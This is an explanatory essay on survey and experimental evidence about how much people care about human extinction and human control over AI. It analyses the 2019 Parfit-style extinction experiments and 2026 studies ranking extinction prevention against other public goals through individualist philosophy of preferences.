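# Survey evidence on how much people care about humanity's long-term future and human control over AI

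## Which preferences an individualist view counts and what surveys can measure

Psychologists, polling firms and campaigning organisations survey the public about how bad human extinction would be, what people today should give up for later generations, and who should make the important decisions once AI systems outperform humans at most mental work. They usually want to find out what the public believes or would support. The results also bear on the older philosophical question of why the fate of humanity as a whole should matter at all.

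On the individualist view, humanity's collective fate matters only through its effects on individuals. An individualist can easily explain why a nuclear war would be terrible, since it would kill and maim people. It is harder to explain what would be wrong if people stopped having children and the last generation died peacefully of old age, or if people lived in comfort among machines they could no longer overrule. Perhaps nobody would suffer in either case. An individualist can still object that many people do not want these outcomes, and that frustrating people's preferences counts against an outcome. The strength of this argument depends on how many people have such preferences, how much they would give up to satisfy them, and whether the preferences persist when the question is reworded or a year passes.

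An individualist can also argue against extinction without appealing to preferences. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) defended the claim that causing someone to exist can benefit that person if their life is worth living. If so, extinction would prevent an enormous number of benefits. But Parfit did not hold that failing to come into existence is bad for anyone, so it is unclear how strong a complaint against extinction this supports. The argument from preferences avoids this problem because it appeals to the wishes of people who already exist.

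### Which wishes count

A 70-year-old woman might want humanity to be flourishing in the year 2500, when she will have been dead for more than four centuries and nothing that happens can affect her. Whether her wish counts depends on which preferences an individualist view includes, and philosophers disagree considerably about that.

A person has a final preference for something if they want it for its own sake, and an instrumental preference if they want it because of what they expect it to bring about. Parfit, who writes of ultimate and instrumental aims, says that being rich is an ultimate aim only for misers. If the woman wants humanity to last only because she hopes that someone will still be reading her poems, her preference is instrumental, and she would lose it if she learned that nobody will. If she instead wants humanity to last for its own sake, her preference is final. It is also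 external, meaning that it concerns what happens to other people or to the world rather than her own life.

On a hedonistic theory of what is good for a person, only her experiences count. Her wish that things go well matters only through the comfort she takes now in believing that they will, and a false belief would comfort her just as much as a true one. On theories that appeal to desires, what matters is whether the thing she wants comes about, even if she never finds out.

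Parfit calls the simplest theory of this kind the Unrestricted Theory. On this theory, the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils all her desires, whatever they are about, so the woman's wish counts in full. Parfit rejects the theory with an example in which he meets a stranger who has a disease that people believe is fatal, and strongly wants the stranger to recover. Much later, when Parfit has forgotten the meeting, the stranger does recover. It is hard to believe that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better. The woman's case looks much the same, since her wish is also about strangers and she will never learn how it turned out.

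Parfit thinks it more plausible to count only desires about one's own life, a restriction he calls the Success Theory. He gives the example of a parent in exile who can get no news of his children. If the parent simply wants their lives to go well, and an avalanche kills one of them, the death is not bad for him on this theory. If he tried to give them a good start in life, and his own mistakes ruin their lives, that is bad for him because he wanted to be a successful parent, even though he never hears of it. Parfit argues that the same is true if the children's lives fall apart only after he has died, since his death only ensures that he will never know.

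So the Success Theory excludes the woman's wish because of what it is about, not because it concerns the future. Rephrasing it as a desire to live the life of someone whose species flourishes does not help, because Parfit dismisses that as a change in what one can truly say about a person, not a change in her. But if she spent thirty years building a seed bank to feed people in later centuries, her desire that the work should succeed is about her own life, and it counts. Presumably far more people want humanity to last than have put part of their lives into making it last, and a poll question about the wish alone does not separate the two groups.

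Parfit's verdict also concerns only what makes a life go better for the person who lives it. An individualist could accept it and still count the woman's wish, on the grounds that frustrating a person's wish makes an outcome worse even if it doesn't make that person's life worse. People carry out a dead friend's instructions, for example, without supposing that the friend benefits.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would leave it out for another reason. According to *Preference*, a short online summary by BLTC Research, his *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) distinguishes personal preferences, which are about what a person herself does or gets, from external preferences, which are about what other people do or get. Dworkin argues that people have a right to equal consideration when a society assigns goods and opportunities, and that this means respecting their personal preferences and ignoring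 their external ones, to avoid double counting. Suppose that two patients need and want the same dose of medicine, and a healthy neighbour wants the first patient to have it. If the hospital counts all three wishes, the first patient gets the dose because somebody likes her better. *External Preferences and Liberal Equality* (1994) traces the argument to Dworkin's essays on reverse discrimination and pornography, and locates the problem in a moral inconsistency, regardless of how double counting affects the total.

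The woman's wish is external, so Dworkin's rule excludes it, but his reason for the rule fits her wish rather loosely. Her wish does not favour one neighbour over another, and the people of 2500 do not yet have preferences that hers could duplicate. It comes closer to what troubled him when protecting the people of 2500 requires people today to give up something they want for themselves, because her wish then weighs against their personal claims. Preferences about AI are mixed. Somebody who wants a say over the systems that decide on her loan or medical treatment has a preference that is at least partly personal, so Dworkin's rule probably excludes less of the public's concern about control over AI than of its concern about the far future.

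The economist Harsanyi, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, sorts preferences mainly by the information behind them. He does not object to preferences merely because they concern other people. He notes that parents who make sacrifices for their children do so mainly for the children's happiness, not for the pleasure of helping. But some preferences rest on mistakes. In his example, Ron has pneumonia and prefers medicine B to medicine A because he falsely believes that B works better. Harsanyi counts Ron's informed preference, the one he would have if he had all the relevant facts and made full use of them, which is for A. Harsanyi also discards what he calls spurious preferences, including those that people profess, and may even persuade themselves they have, because they think them fashionable or sophisticated. This is a problem for surveys, because telling an interviewer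 that you hope for a good future for humanity makes a good impression.

The woman's wish passes Harsanyi's test if she would still hold it with better information. If she wants humanity to flourish in 2500 because she wrongly assumes that her church will still exist then, her informed preference may differ from the one she reports. In a note on wishes about the distant future, Harsanyi doubts that anyone needs a rule to exclude them from a person's own utility (his measure of how far her informed preferences are satisfied), because a sensible person will give them such low priority that they have virtually no effect on it. He does remove them, along with all other external preferences, from the social utility function, which represents what is good for society as a whole. Surveys can check his guess that people give such wishes low priority, but they can't refute the removal, which is a matter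 of principle.

### Whether other things depend on humanity's future

Counting only preferences about a person's own life would exclude much less if the value of things in that life depended on humanity's future. Scheffler (2012) argues in *The Afterlife* that it does. By "afterlife" he means the continued lives of other people after one's own death. He asks the reader to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after the reader dies. He thinks few people would be indifferent to this. A scientist looking for a cure for cancer would have less reason to continue, because the cure may be a long way off and most of its benefits would go to patients not yet born. Writers would lose their later readers, and people who keep up a tradition would have no future generation to inherit it.

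The asteroid also kills the reader's friends and children, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. Scheffler therefore turns to a case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which humans have become infertile but everyone now alive lives to the usual age. His "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would doubt the value of much of what they do, see less reason to do it and care about it less. He thinks this might extend even to music and good food, though he does not insist on it.

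If the conjecture is true, people not only want humanity to survive for its own sake but also need it to survive for their present activities to seem worthwhile. That need would give even a Success Theorist some reason to care about humanity's survival. Whether it gives the woman of 70 a stake in the year 2500 is less clear, because the end is close in both of Scheffler's cases. He acknowledges that humanity will die out eventually, and that prospect does not seem to stop anyone from gardening or doing cancer research. The conjecture therefore supports a need for the next few generations better than a need for the twenty-sixth century.

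Scheffler also draws the bolder conclusion that the arrival of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival and that of the people we love. He reasons that people would treat universal infertility as a catastrophe, but nobody treats it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will die fairly soon.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, replies that the infertile world contains two losses: no new generations come, and the present generation dies. The despair in the novel may be a response to the combination. Hiller compares this to a traveller who sets out across a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Suppose the trip is worth 110 with both kinds of fruit, 100 with only the oranges, and 0 with neither. Losing the apples first then lowers the trip's value by 10, and losing the oranges afterwards lowers it by 100. The oranges may still be worth no more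 than the apples, because the trip might also be worth 100 with only the apples. The second loss is larger because it leaves the traveller with no fruit. A proper comparison of the generations would have to include the case that Scheffler leaves out, in which people now alive live on indefinitely and nobody comes after them. Hiller suspects that many people would choose this over mortal lives with successors.

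The reply defeats Scheffler's comparison, but it does less to weaken the claim an individualist needs. People are mortal, so the relevant question is how much mortal people want humanity to continue, not how they would rank that against a very long life for themselves. Hiller anticipates something like this objection and answers that people may, at a deeper level, care much less about future generations than about present ones. That may be true, but people still have the preference now, even if it would fade in other circumstances.

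Hiller's claim that the matter is empirical is better supported. Scheffler describes his account of how people would react as speculation, and he says that his "we" covers only those who share the attitudes he describes, in the first instance people who do not believe in a life after death. Hiller finds evidence on both sides. Economists and psychologists have found that people discount benefits to future generations quite steeply, and people keep emitting greenhouse gases. But research on generativity, the concern for later generations that Erik Erikson described in 1950 as typical of older adults in good conditions, suggests that people do care. Hiller also warns that people may say in surveys that they value future generations while their purchases suggest otherwise, but concedes that purchases may not reflect values that people hold more deeply.

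### What an answer records

If a pollster telephoned the woman of 70, she might agree that human extinction would be bad. That is a moral judgment, and people make such judgments about many things that don't move them emotionally. Scheffler distinguishes believing that something is valuable from valuing it. Valuing something includes the belief, but also a readiness to feel certain emotions about it and to treat facts about it as reasons for action.

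She may also tell the pollster that she wants humanity to survive, which is a preference. She may say that she is worried about AI wiping people out within fifty years. This fear combines her dislike of the outcome with her estimate of its probability, so a news story might double her worry without changing her preference. And she may back a law that halts the development of more powerful AI. Her support could come from her hopes for humanity, but it could just as well come from concern about her grandson's job prospects or a dislike of technology companies.

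Of these four attitudes, an individualist directly counts only the preference. The others are evidence about it, and they can make it look stronger or weaker than it is. Someone who cares intensely about humanity's survival may report no fear because he thinks extinction very unlikely, and may oppose the law because he expects it to fail, while someone who cares little may vote for it. Moral judgments are probably better evidence than fears, because people usually want to avoid what they judge to be terrible. But respondents can call an outcome terrible without giving anything up. Researchers elicited judgments of this sort in experiments published in 2019, which asked respondents to consider Parfit's comparison of peace, near-extinction and extinction.

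### Four questions for every study

Pollsters question a sample, typically hundreds or thousands of people, to estimate the views of a whole population. A sample is representative if they have selected or weighted the respondents to match that population in traits such as age, sex and education. People who volunteer on a survey site may differ from everyone else in ways that nobody has measured. The margin of error is how far an estimate is likely to be off because of chance in who was sampled. For a random sample of 1,000 people and a result near 50%, it is about three percentage points either way at the usual 95% confidence level. It does not cover errors from a biased question or an unrepresentative sample. In an experiment, researchers use random assignment to decide which respondents read which version of a question. The groups then differ at the outset only by chance, so if their answers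 differ by more than chance would explain, the version they read made the difference. When the versions differ only in their phrasing or in the answers they offer, the result is a wording effect.

"Human extinction" is a clear enough outcome to ask people about, but "losing control of AI" is ambiguous. Human control over AI is people's ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems and to decide what role these have in society, and people could lose some of this without losing all of it. Human disempowerment is a broader term. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a condition in which people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and argues that this could happen gradually as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) distinguishes domination, where AI systems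 have illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build good lives, and disenfranchisement, where humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. The people of 2500 might be healthy, rich and disenfranchised, and a survey that has asked the woman of 70 only about flourishing cannot show whether she would say that they were flourishing.

It also matters whether the preference is final or instrumental. Someone who wants people to control AI only because she expects uncontrolled systems to do harm would drop her objection if convincingly shown that they are safe, but someone who wants control for its own sake would not. Researchers can test for this difference by telling respondents to assume that the systems are safe, and experiments on how much people value deciding for themselves are also relevant. Respondents may not always know which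 kind of preference they have. Harsanyi describes how means turn into ends, as when an engineering student takes up mathematics because it is useful and comes to enjoy it for itself. A person who has long thought of control as a safeguard could come to value it for its own sake in the same way.

The strength of a preference is also ambiguous. Harsanyi notes that wanting one thing more than another can mean that the desire feels more intense, that the person would choose to have it satisfied first, or that she acts on it over the other. His smoker, Jack, would much rather quit, yet his urge to smoke usually prevails and may well feel stronger. A rating scale from "not important" to "extremely important" comes closest to measuring intensity. A forced choice between preventing extinction and some other public goal measures priority, and a donation measures what people act on. For an individualist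 who follows Harsanyi, priority is what matters. A plain "yes, I want humanity to survive" does not reveal priority, because it shows only that the respondent prefers survival to extinction, not how she ranks survival against other goals.

The remaining question is how stable the preference is when the wording changes, people learn new information or time passes. If people change their answer after learning a relevant fact, Harsanyi would treat the earlier answer as mistaken and count the later one. But if they change it because the pollster listed the options in another order, they probably had no settled preference.

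## The 2019 experiments on whether extinction is worse than near-extinction

A person can think human extinction terrible simply because it would kill everyone now alive. To find out whether people also mind humanity coming to an end, researchers have to separate the two concerns. Parfit suggested a way to do this in the last chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, where he asks readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is clearly best and the war that kills everyone is clearly worst. The harder question is whether the difference in badness is greater between peace and 99% dead or between 99% and 100% dead.

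The step from peace to 99% killed adds nearly all of the deaths, so someone who cares only about the victims should choose it. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's future should choose the final step, from 99% to 100%, because humanity could recover only from the smaller war. Parfit chose the final step and predicted that most people would disagree. According to the EA Forum's reference article *Derek Parfit*, he reasoned that most of the people who could ever live have not been born yet, and only the war that kills everyone prevents all of them from existing.

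Near the end of his life, Parfit (2017) still thought it would probably be very much worse if there were no future people, given what they could achieve over the next million or billion years. He conceded that the opposing view is not obviously mistaken, since one may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one. Many individualists start from that doubt, so they can't simply adopt his conclusion. But his prediction about what other people think matters to them, because it concerns what people care about.

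### How the researchers adapted the comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested the prediction in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. Schubert writes in a blog post with the same title that philosophers had often cited the prediction but nobody had tested it. The three outcomes in the test were no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. They dropped the word "peace" because of its pleasant associations, and they saw no reason to specify a nuclear war. They lowered 99% to 80% so that respondents would find humanity's recovery plausible.

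Lowering the death toll in near-extinction from Parfit's 99% to 80% also changes what an answer means. Suppose a respondent counts every death equally, sets the badness of everyone's death at 1, and adds an amount F for the loss of humanity's future. If she is sure that the survivors of near-extinction would recover, the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction has a badness of 0.8, and the step from near-extinction to extinction has a badness of 0.2 + F. The second step is worse only if F is more than 0.6, which means she has to think that losing the future is worse than the deaths of 60% of the people now alive, or more than four billion people. With Parfit's percentages, F would have to exceed 0.98.

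Schubert and colleagues count a respondent as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they judge the final step, from near-extinction to extinction, to be the bigger one. This test seems demanding if harm is measured in deaths, because someone who thought that losing the future was as bad as three billion deaths would fail it, though real people may not count deaths this way.

### Whether people think extinction bad at all

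The team first asked 183 Americans some simpler questions. Given only the choices "bad" and "not bad", 143 (78%) called human extinction bad. On scales from 1 to 7, with 4 as the midpoint, the average was 5.6 for how bad it would be, 6.0 for how strongly it needs to be prevented, and 5.7 for whether people have a moral obligation to prevent it. Respondents also tended to rate funding work to prevent extinction as more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care (average 5.4).

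About a fifth of these respondents did not call extinction bad, but a yes-or-no question can't show whether they thought it was good or were indifferent. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues added the answer "neither good nor bad" in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026). In their American and Chinese samples, 66% to 70% of respondents chose "bad", 7% to 9% chose "good", and the rest chose the neutral answer. So most of the 2019 respondents who did not call extinction bad were probably indifferent. The funding result also looks less impressive, since Coleman's respondents put preventing extinction below healthcare and poverty when asked to rank a list of goals.

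People in the 2019 survey who expected a better future tended to judge extinction to be worse, with a correlation of 0.51, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On average, respondents thought that if humanity survives, the future will be about as good as the present (4.5 on a scale where 4 means equally good). People who described themselves as generally optimistic also tended to judge extinction to be worse, but the correlation was weaker (0.32). It was weaker still for people who agreed that a new happy person makes the world better (0.22).

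### Five versions of the question

The main experiments had 1,251 British and 855 American respondents. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions and registered their predictions in advance. One version, the control, contained only the three outcomes above. The other four altered either how much respondents would feel for the victims or how much they would think about the future:

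- In the zebra version, the catastrophe kills 80% or 100% of the world's zebras. The researchers expected people to feel less for individual zebras than for individual humans, and they picked a species whose loss would hardly affect people.
- In the sterilisation version, nobody dies, but 80% or 100% of the world's population can no longer have children.
- In the reminder version, respondents read the control outcomes and a request to consider the long-term consequences. It added that humanity could go on to a long future if it does not go extinct, even after a catastrophe that kills most people, and that it has no future if everyone dies.
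- In the utopia version, humanity goes on to live for a very long time without wars, crime or sadness, in a world better than today's in every conceivable way. After the catastrophe that kills 80%, humanity first recovers to its original size and then reaches the same utopia. If everyone dies, all human knowledge and culture are lost forever.

Respondents ranked the three outcomes from best to worst. Those who put no catastrophe first and the 100% catastrophe last then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, first among people who gave that ranking, as the researchers report it, and then among everyone who read that version.

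| Version | UK, expected ranking only | UK, everyone | US, expected ranking only | US, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% (50 of 213) | 19% (of 257) | 19% (27 of 144) | 16% (of 164) |
| Zebras | 44% (98 of 221) | 40% (of 246) | 35% (55 of 159) | 32% (of 172) |
| Sterilisation | 47% (97 of 208) | 38% (of 252) | 29% (44 of 153) | 26% (of 167) |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% (97 of 193) | 39% (of 248) | 39% (58 of 147) | 33% (of 177) |
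| Utopian future | 77% (165 of 215) | 67% (of 248) | 67% (105 of 157) | 60% (of 175) |

Parfit's prediction held in both countries. Every alteration raised the share of people who judged extinction uniquely bad, and every increase was statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the United States. A few of the test statistics printed for the British experiment don't match its counts, apparently because some figures were misplaced, but the counts themselves leave little doubt that the share rose.

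The team also gave the control and utopia versions to 196 students at the University of Oxford. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% in the utopia version. The last group was 71 people who named reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of a comparable permanent loss) as their most important cause. The researchers recruited them through social media groups on existential risk and the newsletter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In this group, 24 of 28 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 35 of 37 (95%) in the utopia version.

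Schubert and colleagues take this last result as support for their test because it connects people's answers with how they behave. That is reasonable, but many of these people had presumably already met Parfit's comparison and the case for his answer, so they may have learned the answer from the movement they joined. Their answers do at least suggest that people who have thought about the question for a long time don't need a description of utopia to prompt them to give Parfit's answer.

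### Putting the excluded respondents back

The researchers asked about the two steps only if a respondent gave the expected ranking, which excluded 44 of the 257 people in the British control group. If everyone excluded this way is counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the British figure falls from 23% to 19% and the American figure from 19% to 16%, which fits Parfit's prediction slightly better.

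The results for the other versions change more. British respondents who read the reminder are no longer evenly split, since 97 of 248 is 39%, about the same as in the zebra and sterilisation versions. The utopian version still produces a majority in both countries. The effect of the reminder shrinks from 27 percentage points to 20 in Britain, and from 21 to 16 in the United States.

These smaller effects are also more trustworthy. Random assignment makes the complete groups comparable, but respondents gave their rankings after reading the different texts, and the share who dropped out in Britain ranged from 10% for zebras to 22% for the reminder. The people who remained may therefore have differed between groups. In the United States, the effect of sterilisation is probably real but small. The researchers found a p-value of 0.059, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least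 that large about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% limit. The same test on everyone gives about 4%, which is below it.

In the conference talk *Psychology of Existential Risk and Long-Termism*, Schubert (2018) said that about 10% of people were excluded and advised against reading much into their answers, because online surveys always attract some that are hard to understand. That may well explain most of the exclusions, but it is less convincing for the Oxford students, since 34 of the 99 who read the control version gave another ranking.

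Some unexpected rankings make sense. A respondent might think extinction kinder than leaving a fifth of humanity to live in the ruins, or think that the world would be better without people. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, counts pro-extinctionist views among the three main positions on the ethics of extinction. Neither respondent would find extinction uniquely bad, but someone who wants a much smaller human population and would hate for humanity to die out would rank near-extinction best and extinction worst. For that person, only the final step, from near-extinction to extinction, is bad. The researchers excluded people with this ranking too, so 19% and 16% are minimums. If every excluded person had chosen the final step, the control figures would be 37% in Britain and 29% in the United States, which are still minorities.

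### Do people not care, or do they not think of it?

Most people may care little about whether humanity continues, or they may care but not think of it because a question about billions of deaths draws their attention to the victims. The difference matters to an individualist. If people don't care, extinction frustrates few preferences beyond the wish of those alive not to die. If they do care, it also frustrates a preference that the control question mostly fails to measure.

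Schubert and colleagues lean towards inattention as the explanation, and Warren (2019), in *We're not great at thinking about the long-term consequences of catastrophes*, presents the results to readers of the British Psychological Society in much the same way. Their best evidence is the reminder. Schubert points out in his talk that it contains only inferences that respondents in the control group could have drawn for themselves. Since these couple of sentences can double the share who find extinction uniquely bad, many people presumably had not drawn those inferences.

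However, the reminder is one-sided. The researchers asked respondents, partly in bold type, to remember one kind of consequence, and some respondents may have guessed what they were supposed to weigh. A fairer test would also give another group an equally emphatic reminder of the people who die. When an audience member at Schubert's talk asked whether the team had considered a version that emphasised suffering, Schubert said they had not.

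The reminder may also have changed what people believed about recovery. Suppose the respondent in the earlier calculation gives humanity a probability r of recovering after 80% of people die. Near-extinction then carries some risk of losing the future too, so its badness is 0.8 + (1 − r)F, and going from there to extinction adds 0.2 + rF. This final step is the bigger one only if (2r − 1)F is more than 0.6. If she thinks recovery is no more likely than not, she will therefore never find extinction uniquely bad, however much she cares about the future. If she puts the chance of recovery at 80%, F has to be more than 1, so she must consider losing the future worse than everyone's death.

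Respondents in the control group read nothing about recovery. Some may have cared intensely about humanity's future but assumed that the smaller catastrophe would end it anyway. Respondents who got the reminder read that recovery was possible. This explanation differs from inattention, but both imply that the control question underestimates how much people care.

The sterilisation version counts against both explanations. It closely resembles Scheffler's infertile world, and because it involves no killing, concern for humanity's future should have been easier to detect. Yet among those who gave the expected ranking, 53% of the British and 71% of the Americans still saw a bigger difference between nobody and 80% of people becoming sterile than between 80% and everyone. Perhaps many respondents care more about billions of people who wanted children and can't have them than about whether humanity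 continues. But respondents were not told that universal sterility would end humanity, and some may have expected doctors to find a way around it. A version that stated this outcome explicitly would have been more informative.

Choosing the earlier step is not necessarily an oversight, either. In *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a contractualist approach, judging conduct by what people could justify to one another. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She accepts only the last two. By that standard, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people already involves most of what is wrong with one that kills everybody. Torres's list also includes equivalence views, which hold that extinction is bad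 only because of how it comes about. A respondent with a view like these could agree with the whole reminder and still give the same answer.

The researchers also found that people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of questions with tempting wrong answers, were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that careful thought may lead people to this view, but the association looks weak. The paper gives an odds ratio of 1.2 for the United States and 1.6 for Britain. The 1.6 is probably a misprint, because the British coefficient is smaller than the American one and would give about 1.16. People who score well on such tests also differ from others in ways besides how carefully they think. An experiment that makes people reflect is better evidence, and Caviola et al. (2022) report in *Population ethical intuitions* that prompting respondents to reflect strengthened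 their preference for populations with greater total welfare.

People probably differ in what it takes for them to find extinction uniquely bad, and the table gives a rough idea of how many are in each group. If the alterations only move people toward this view, then 16% to 19% of respondents hold it without any alteration. Another 16% to 20% hold it after reading the reminder, and a further 27% only when assured of a wonderful future. The remaining 33% to 40% either don't find extinction uniquely bad even then or gave an unexpected ranking.

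### Which answer an individualist should count

Harsanyi would count people's informed preferences. Answers in the control condition are poor evidence of these if many respondents did not think past the day of the catastrophe. Answers in the utopia condition have a different problem, because the researchers told respondents to assume that humanity will abolish war and sadness. Nobody knows that this will happen, so accepting the assumption did not make respondents better informed.

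Schubert and colleagues do cite reasons for optimism, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the future could contain at least 10^16 human lives of normal length that are considerably better than the average life today. The public seems less hopeful. Schubert mentions an earlier survey in which people expected the future to be slightly worse than the present, whereas the 183 Americans expected it to be about as good. He sees some good news in this pessimism, because it is easier to inform people about the future than to change their deep moral convictions. But this assumes that the pessimists are wrong, and if they are right, full information would move people away from the utopia answer.

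The utopia answers show that, if the future will be wonderful, most people think losing it along with the last fifth of humanity would be worse than losing the first 80% of people. It is unclear whether they value humanity's survival for its own sake or for the happy lives it would make possible. The philosophical paper *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* (2024) argues that our reasons to prevent extinction come only from the welfare of future lives. Respondents who find extinction uniquely bad only when utopia is certain may agree. If so, they want humanity to survive as a means to happy lives, and they might stop wanting it if they expected a miserable future.

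The experiments don't show how people would judge extinction if the long future were only as good as today or worse, because none of the five versions describes such a future. The utopia version also changes several things at once, since respondents learn that the future will be long and excellent, that recovery is certain, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. In his talk, Schubert called it "a very strong manipulation" and doubted that a weaker one would persuade as many people.

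The answers after the reminder are probably the closest available to what Harsanyi has in mind, because respondents considered the long term without having to accept a promise about it. Among all respondents, the figures are 39% in Britain and 33% in the United States. These respondents were still not fully informed, which would also require thinking hard about the victims and the odds of recovery. An individualist who counts people's current preferences, informed or not, has more reason to use the control figures.

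Both sets of figures come from volunteers on online research sites. The British sample was 35% female with an average age of 37, so it does not represent the country well. The original team ran the American and student replications itself, and mentions five further studies in its supplementary material. Coleman and colleagues asked new samples whether extinction would be bad but did not repeat the comparison of the two steps.

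Schubert concludes in his blog post that the public's views on the badness of extinction "may be relatively unstable", partly because the question is hard and partly because most people have hardly thought about it. The experiments support this in that answers varied with the wording of the question. They can't show whether views change over time, because each respondent read only one version, once.

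### What "uniquely bad" leaves out

Among the British respondents, 44% found extinction uniquely bad for zebras and 23% for humans. This doesn't show that people care more about the survival of zebras than about the survival of humanity, because respondents compared the step from no catastrophe to near-extinction with the step from near-extinction to extinction. The first step presumably seems much less bad when the victims are zebras, so the second can seem bigger even to someone who would give no money to save the species.

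The same holds for the answers about humans. A man who is mildly sorry about near-extinction and slightly sorrier about extinction finds extinction uniquely bad, while a woman who would give up half her income to protect humanity's future may not, if billions of deaths appal her even more than the loss of that future. An individualist who weighs preferences by their strength should give hers far more weight, but only his is counted in this test. The ratings from the 183 Americans are better in this respect because they concern extinction alone, but people can choose 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire without giving anything up.

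## The 2026 studies ranking extinction prevention against other public goals

In studies published in February 2026, Coleman and colleagues set a harder test by asking people to weigh preventing extinction against hospitals and schools. They surveyed 185 Americans in July 2022, 143 people in China in February 2023 and another 251 Americans in March 2024, and ran experiments on 1,000 and 568 Americans in early 2023. All 2,147 participants in the five studies came from online survey panels, so none of the samples is representative. The Chinese sample calls for extra caution because the researchers had to drop 59 of the original 202 people for failing an attention check, compared with only 13 of 198 in the 2022 American survey.

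### What people find bad about extinction

About two-thirds of respondents in the three surveys called extinction within 100 years bad, and 21% to 27% said it would be neither good nor bad. Some of these neutral answers were not firm. The 251 Americans surveyed in 2024 then rated how bad extinction would be, from 1 (not bad at all) to 7 (extremely bad). The average was 5.6, and 74% chose a number above the midpoint. That is about 19 more people than had called extinction bad, so at least that many declined to call it bad and then rated it above the midpoint.

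The Americans surveyed in 2022 also rated a list of reasons why extinction might be good or bad. The reasons they endorsed most strongly for its being bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people who would die. Only the last is about the victims. The loss of progress comes closest to a final preference about humanity, since a person can mind it without thinking of anyone who would be worse off. But the researchers supplied the list, and the 2019 experiments suggest that many people don't think of the long term unless prompted.

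Most respondents also assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe that kills everyone and causes great suffering. They judged a painful extinction worse than a painless one, though on average they thought both were bad. The painless case is more informative for an individualist, but it doesn't isolate a wish for humanity to continue, because even a painless extinction may cut short the lives of everyone alive, including the respondent.

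### The highest priority, or sixth out of eight

When Coleman and colleagues asked the Americans in the 2022 survey about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". Their median estimate was that the world spends 2% of its income on this, and their median preference was 11%. World income was then around 100 trillion dollars a year, so 11% was about 11 trillion. Few of them can have had such a sum in mind, so the safer conclusion is only that most people want more spending than they think there is.

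*Public Opinion about Existential Risk*, a July 2018 online survey of 395 Americans, had a similar result. On a scale from 0 (no resources) to 10 (the government's number one priority), the median respondent rated the government's current effort to prevent extinction at 2.5 and said it should be at 6.2. A reader commented below the post that people would probably answer much the same way about education or healthcare, because they want far more things to be priorities than is possible.

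The 2024 survey solves this problem because respondents ranked eight goals by how important it is for society to prioritise them.

| Goal | Mean rank (1 = most important) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Improving healthcare | 2.63 | 1.55 |
| Reducing poverty | 2.84 | 1.64 |
| Improving education | 3.45 | 1.66 |
| Reducing homelessness | 4.18 | 1.77 |
| Improving law and order | 5.05 | 2.18 |
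| Reducing risks of human extinction in the next 100 years | 5.32 | 2.73 |
| Improving transportation | 5.86 | 1.41 |
| Reducing risks of car crashes | 6.67 | 1.39 |

Preventing extinction ranked sixth, ahead of only transportation and car crashes. Coleman and colleagues conclude that people see preventing extinction as a priority for society, but not the highest one.

The right-hand column shows that respondents disagreed much more about extinction than about anything else. The standard deviation, which measures how widely answers are spread around the mean, would have been about 2.3 if respondents had scattered extinction evenly over all eight places. It was 2.73, which is possible only if answers cluster towards the two ends. With this mean and standard deviation, at least 18% of respondents must have put extinction in their top three and at least 42% in their bottom three. "Sixth" is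 therefore an average of two opposing groups, and few people may actually have ranked extinction there. If strong preferences count for more than weak ones, an individualist should care about the smaller group, which a comparison of averages does not show.

The ranking is also an imperfect measure of how much people care. Respondents did not learn how much healthcare would improve or how far the risk of extinction would fall, so they had to guess how much each effort would achieve. Someone who dreads extinction might still rank prevention low because she doubts that anyone can do much about it. In 2022, 92% said that humanity could take actions that would reduce the risk at least slightly. In one of the experiments, a smaller majority (67%) answered above the midpoint of the scale when asked whether society could "meaningfully" reduce the risk this century. Respondents in 2024 had the most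 faith in governments (5.8 out of 7) and the least in ordinary citizens (3.0). Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that people may think a reduction possible in theory and still doubt that anyone could find the right measures.

Extinction also does badly when compared only with other concerns about AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The study measured what makes people act, which depends on how near and believable a danger seems as well as on how much they want to avoid it.

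### How likely extinction would have to be

People could rank extinction prevention low simply because they think extinction is improbable. To separate this from how much they care about preventing it, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should be the very highest priority. The median for this "required likelihood" was 30% in the United States and 40% in China, while respondents' median estimates of the actual likelihood were 5% and 15%. For 71% of the American respondents and 64% of the Chinese respondents, the required likelihood was higher than their own estimate, so by their own standard extinction is not likely enough for preventing it to be the top priority.

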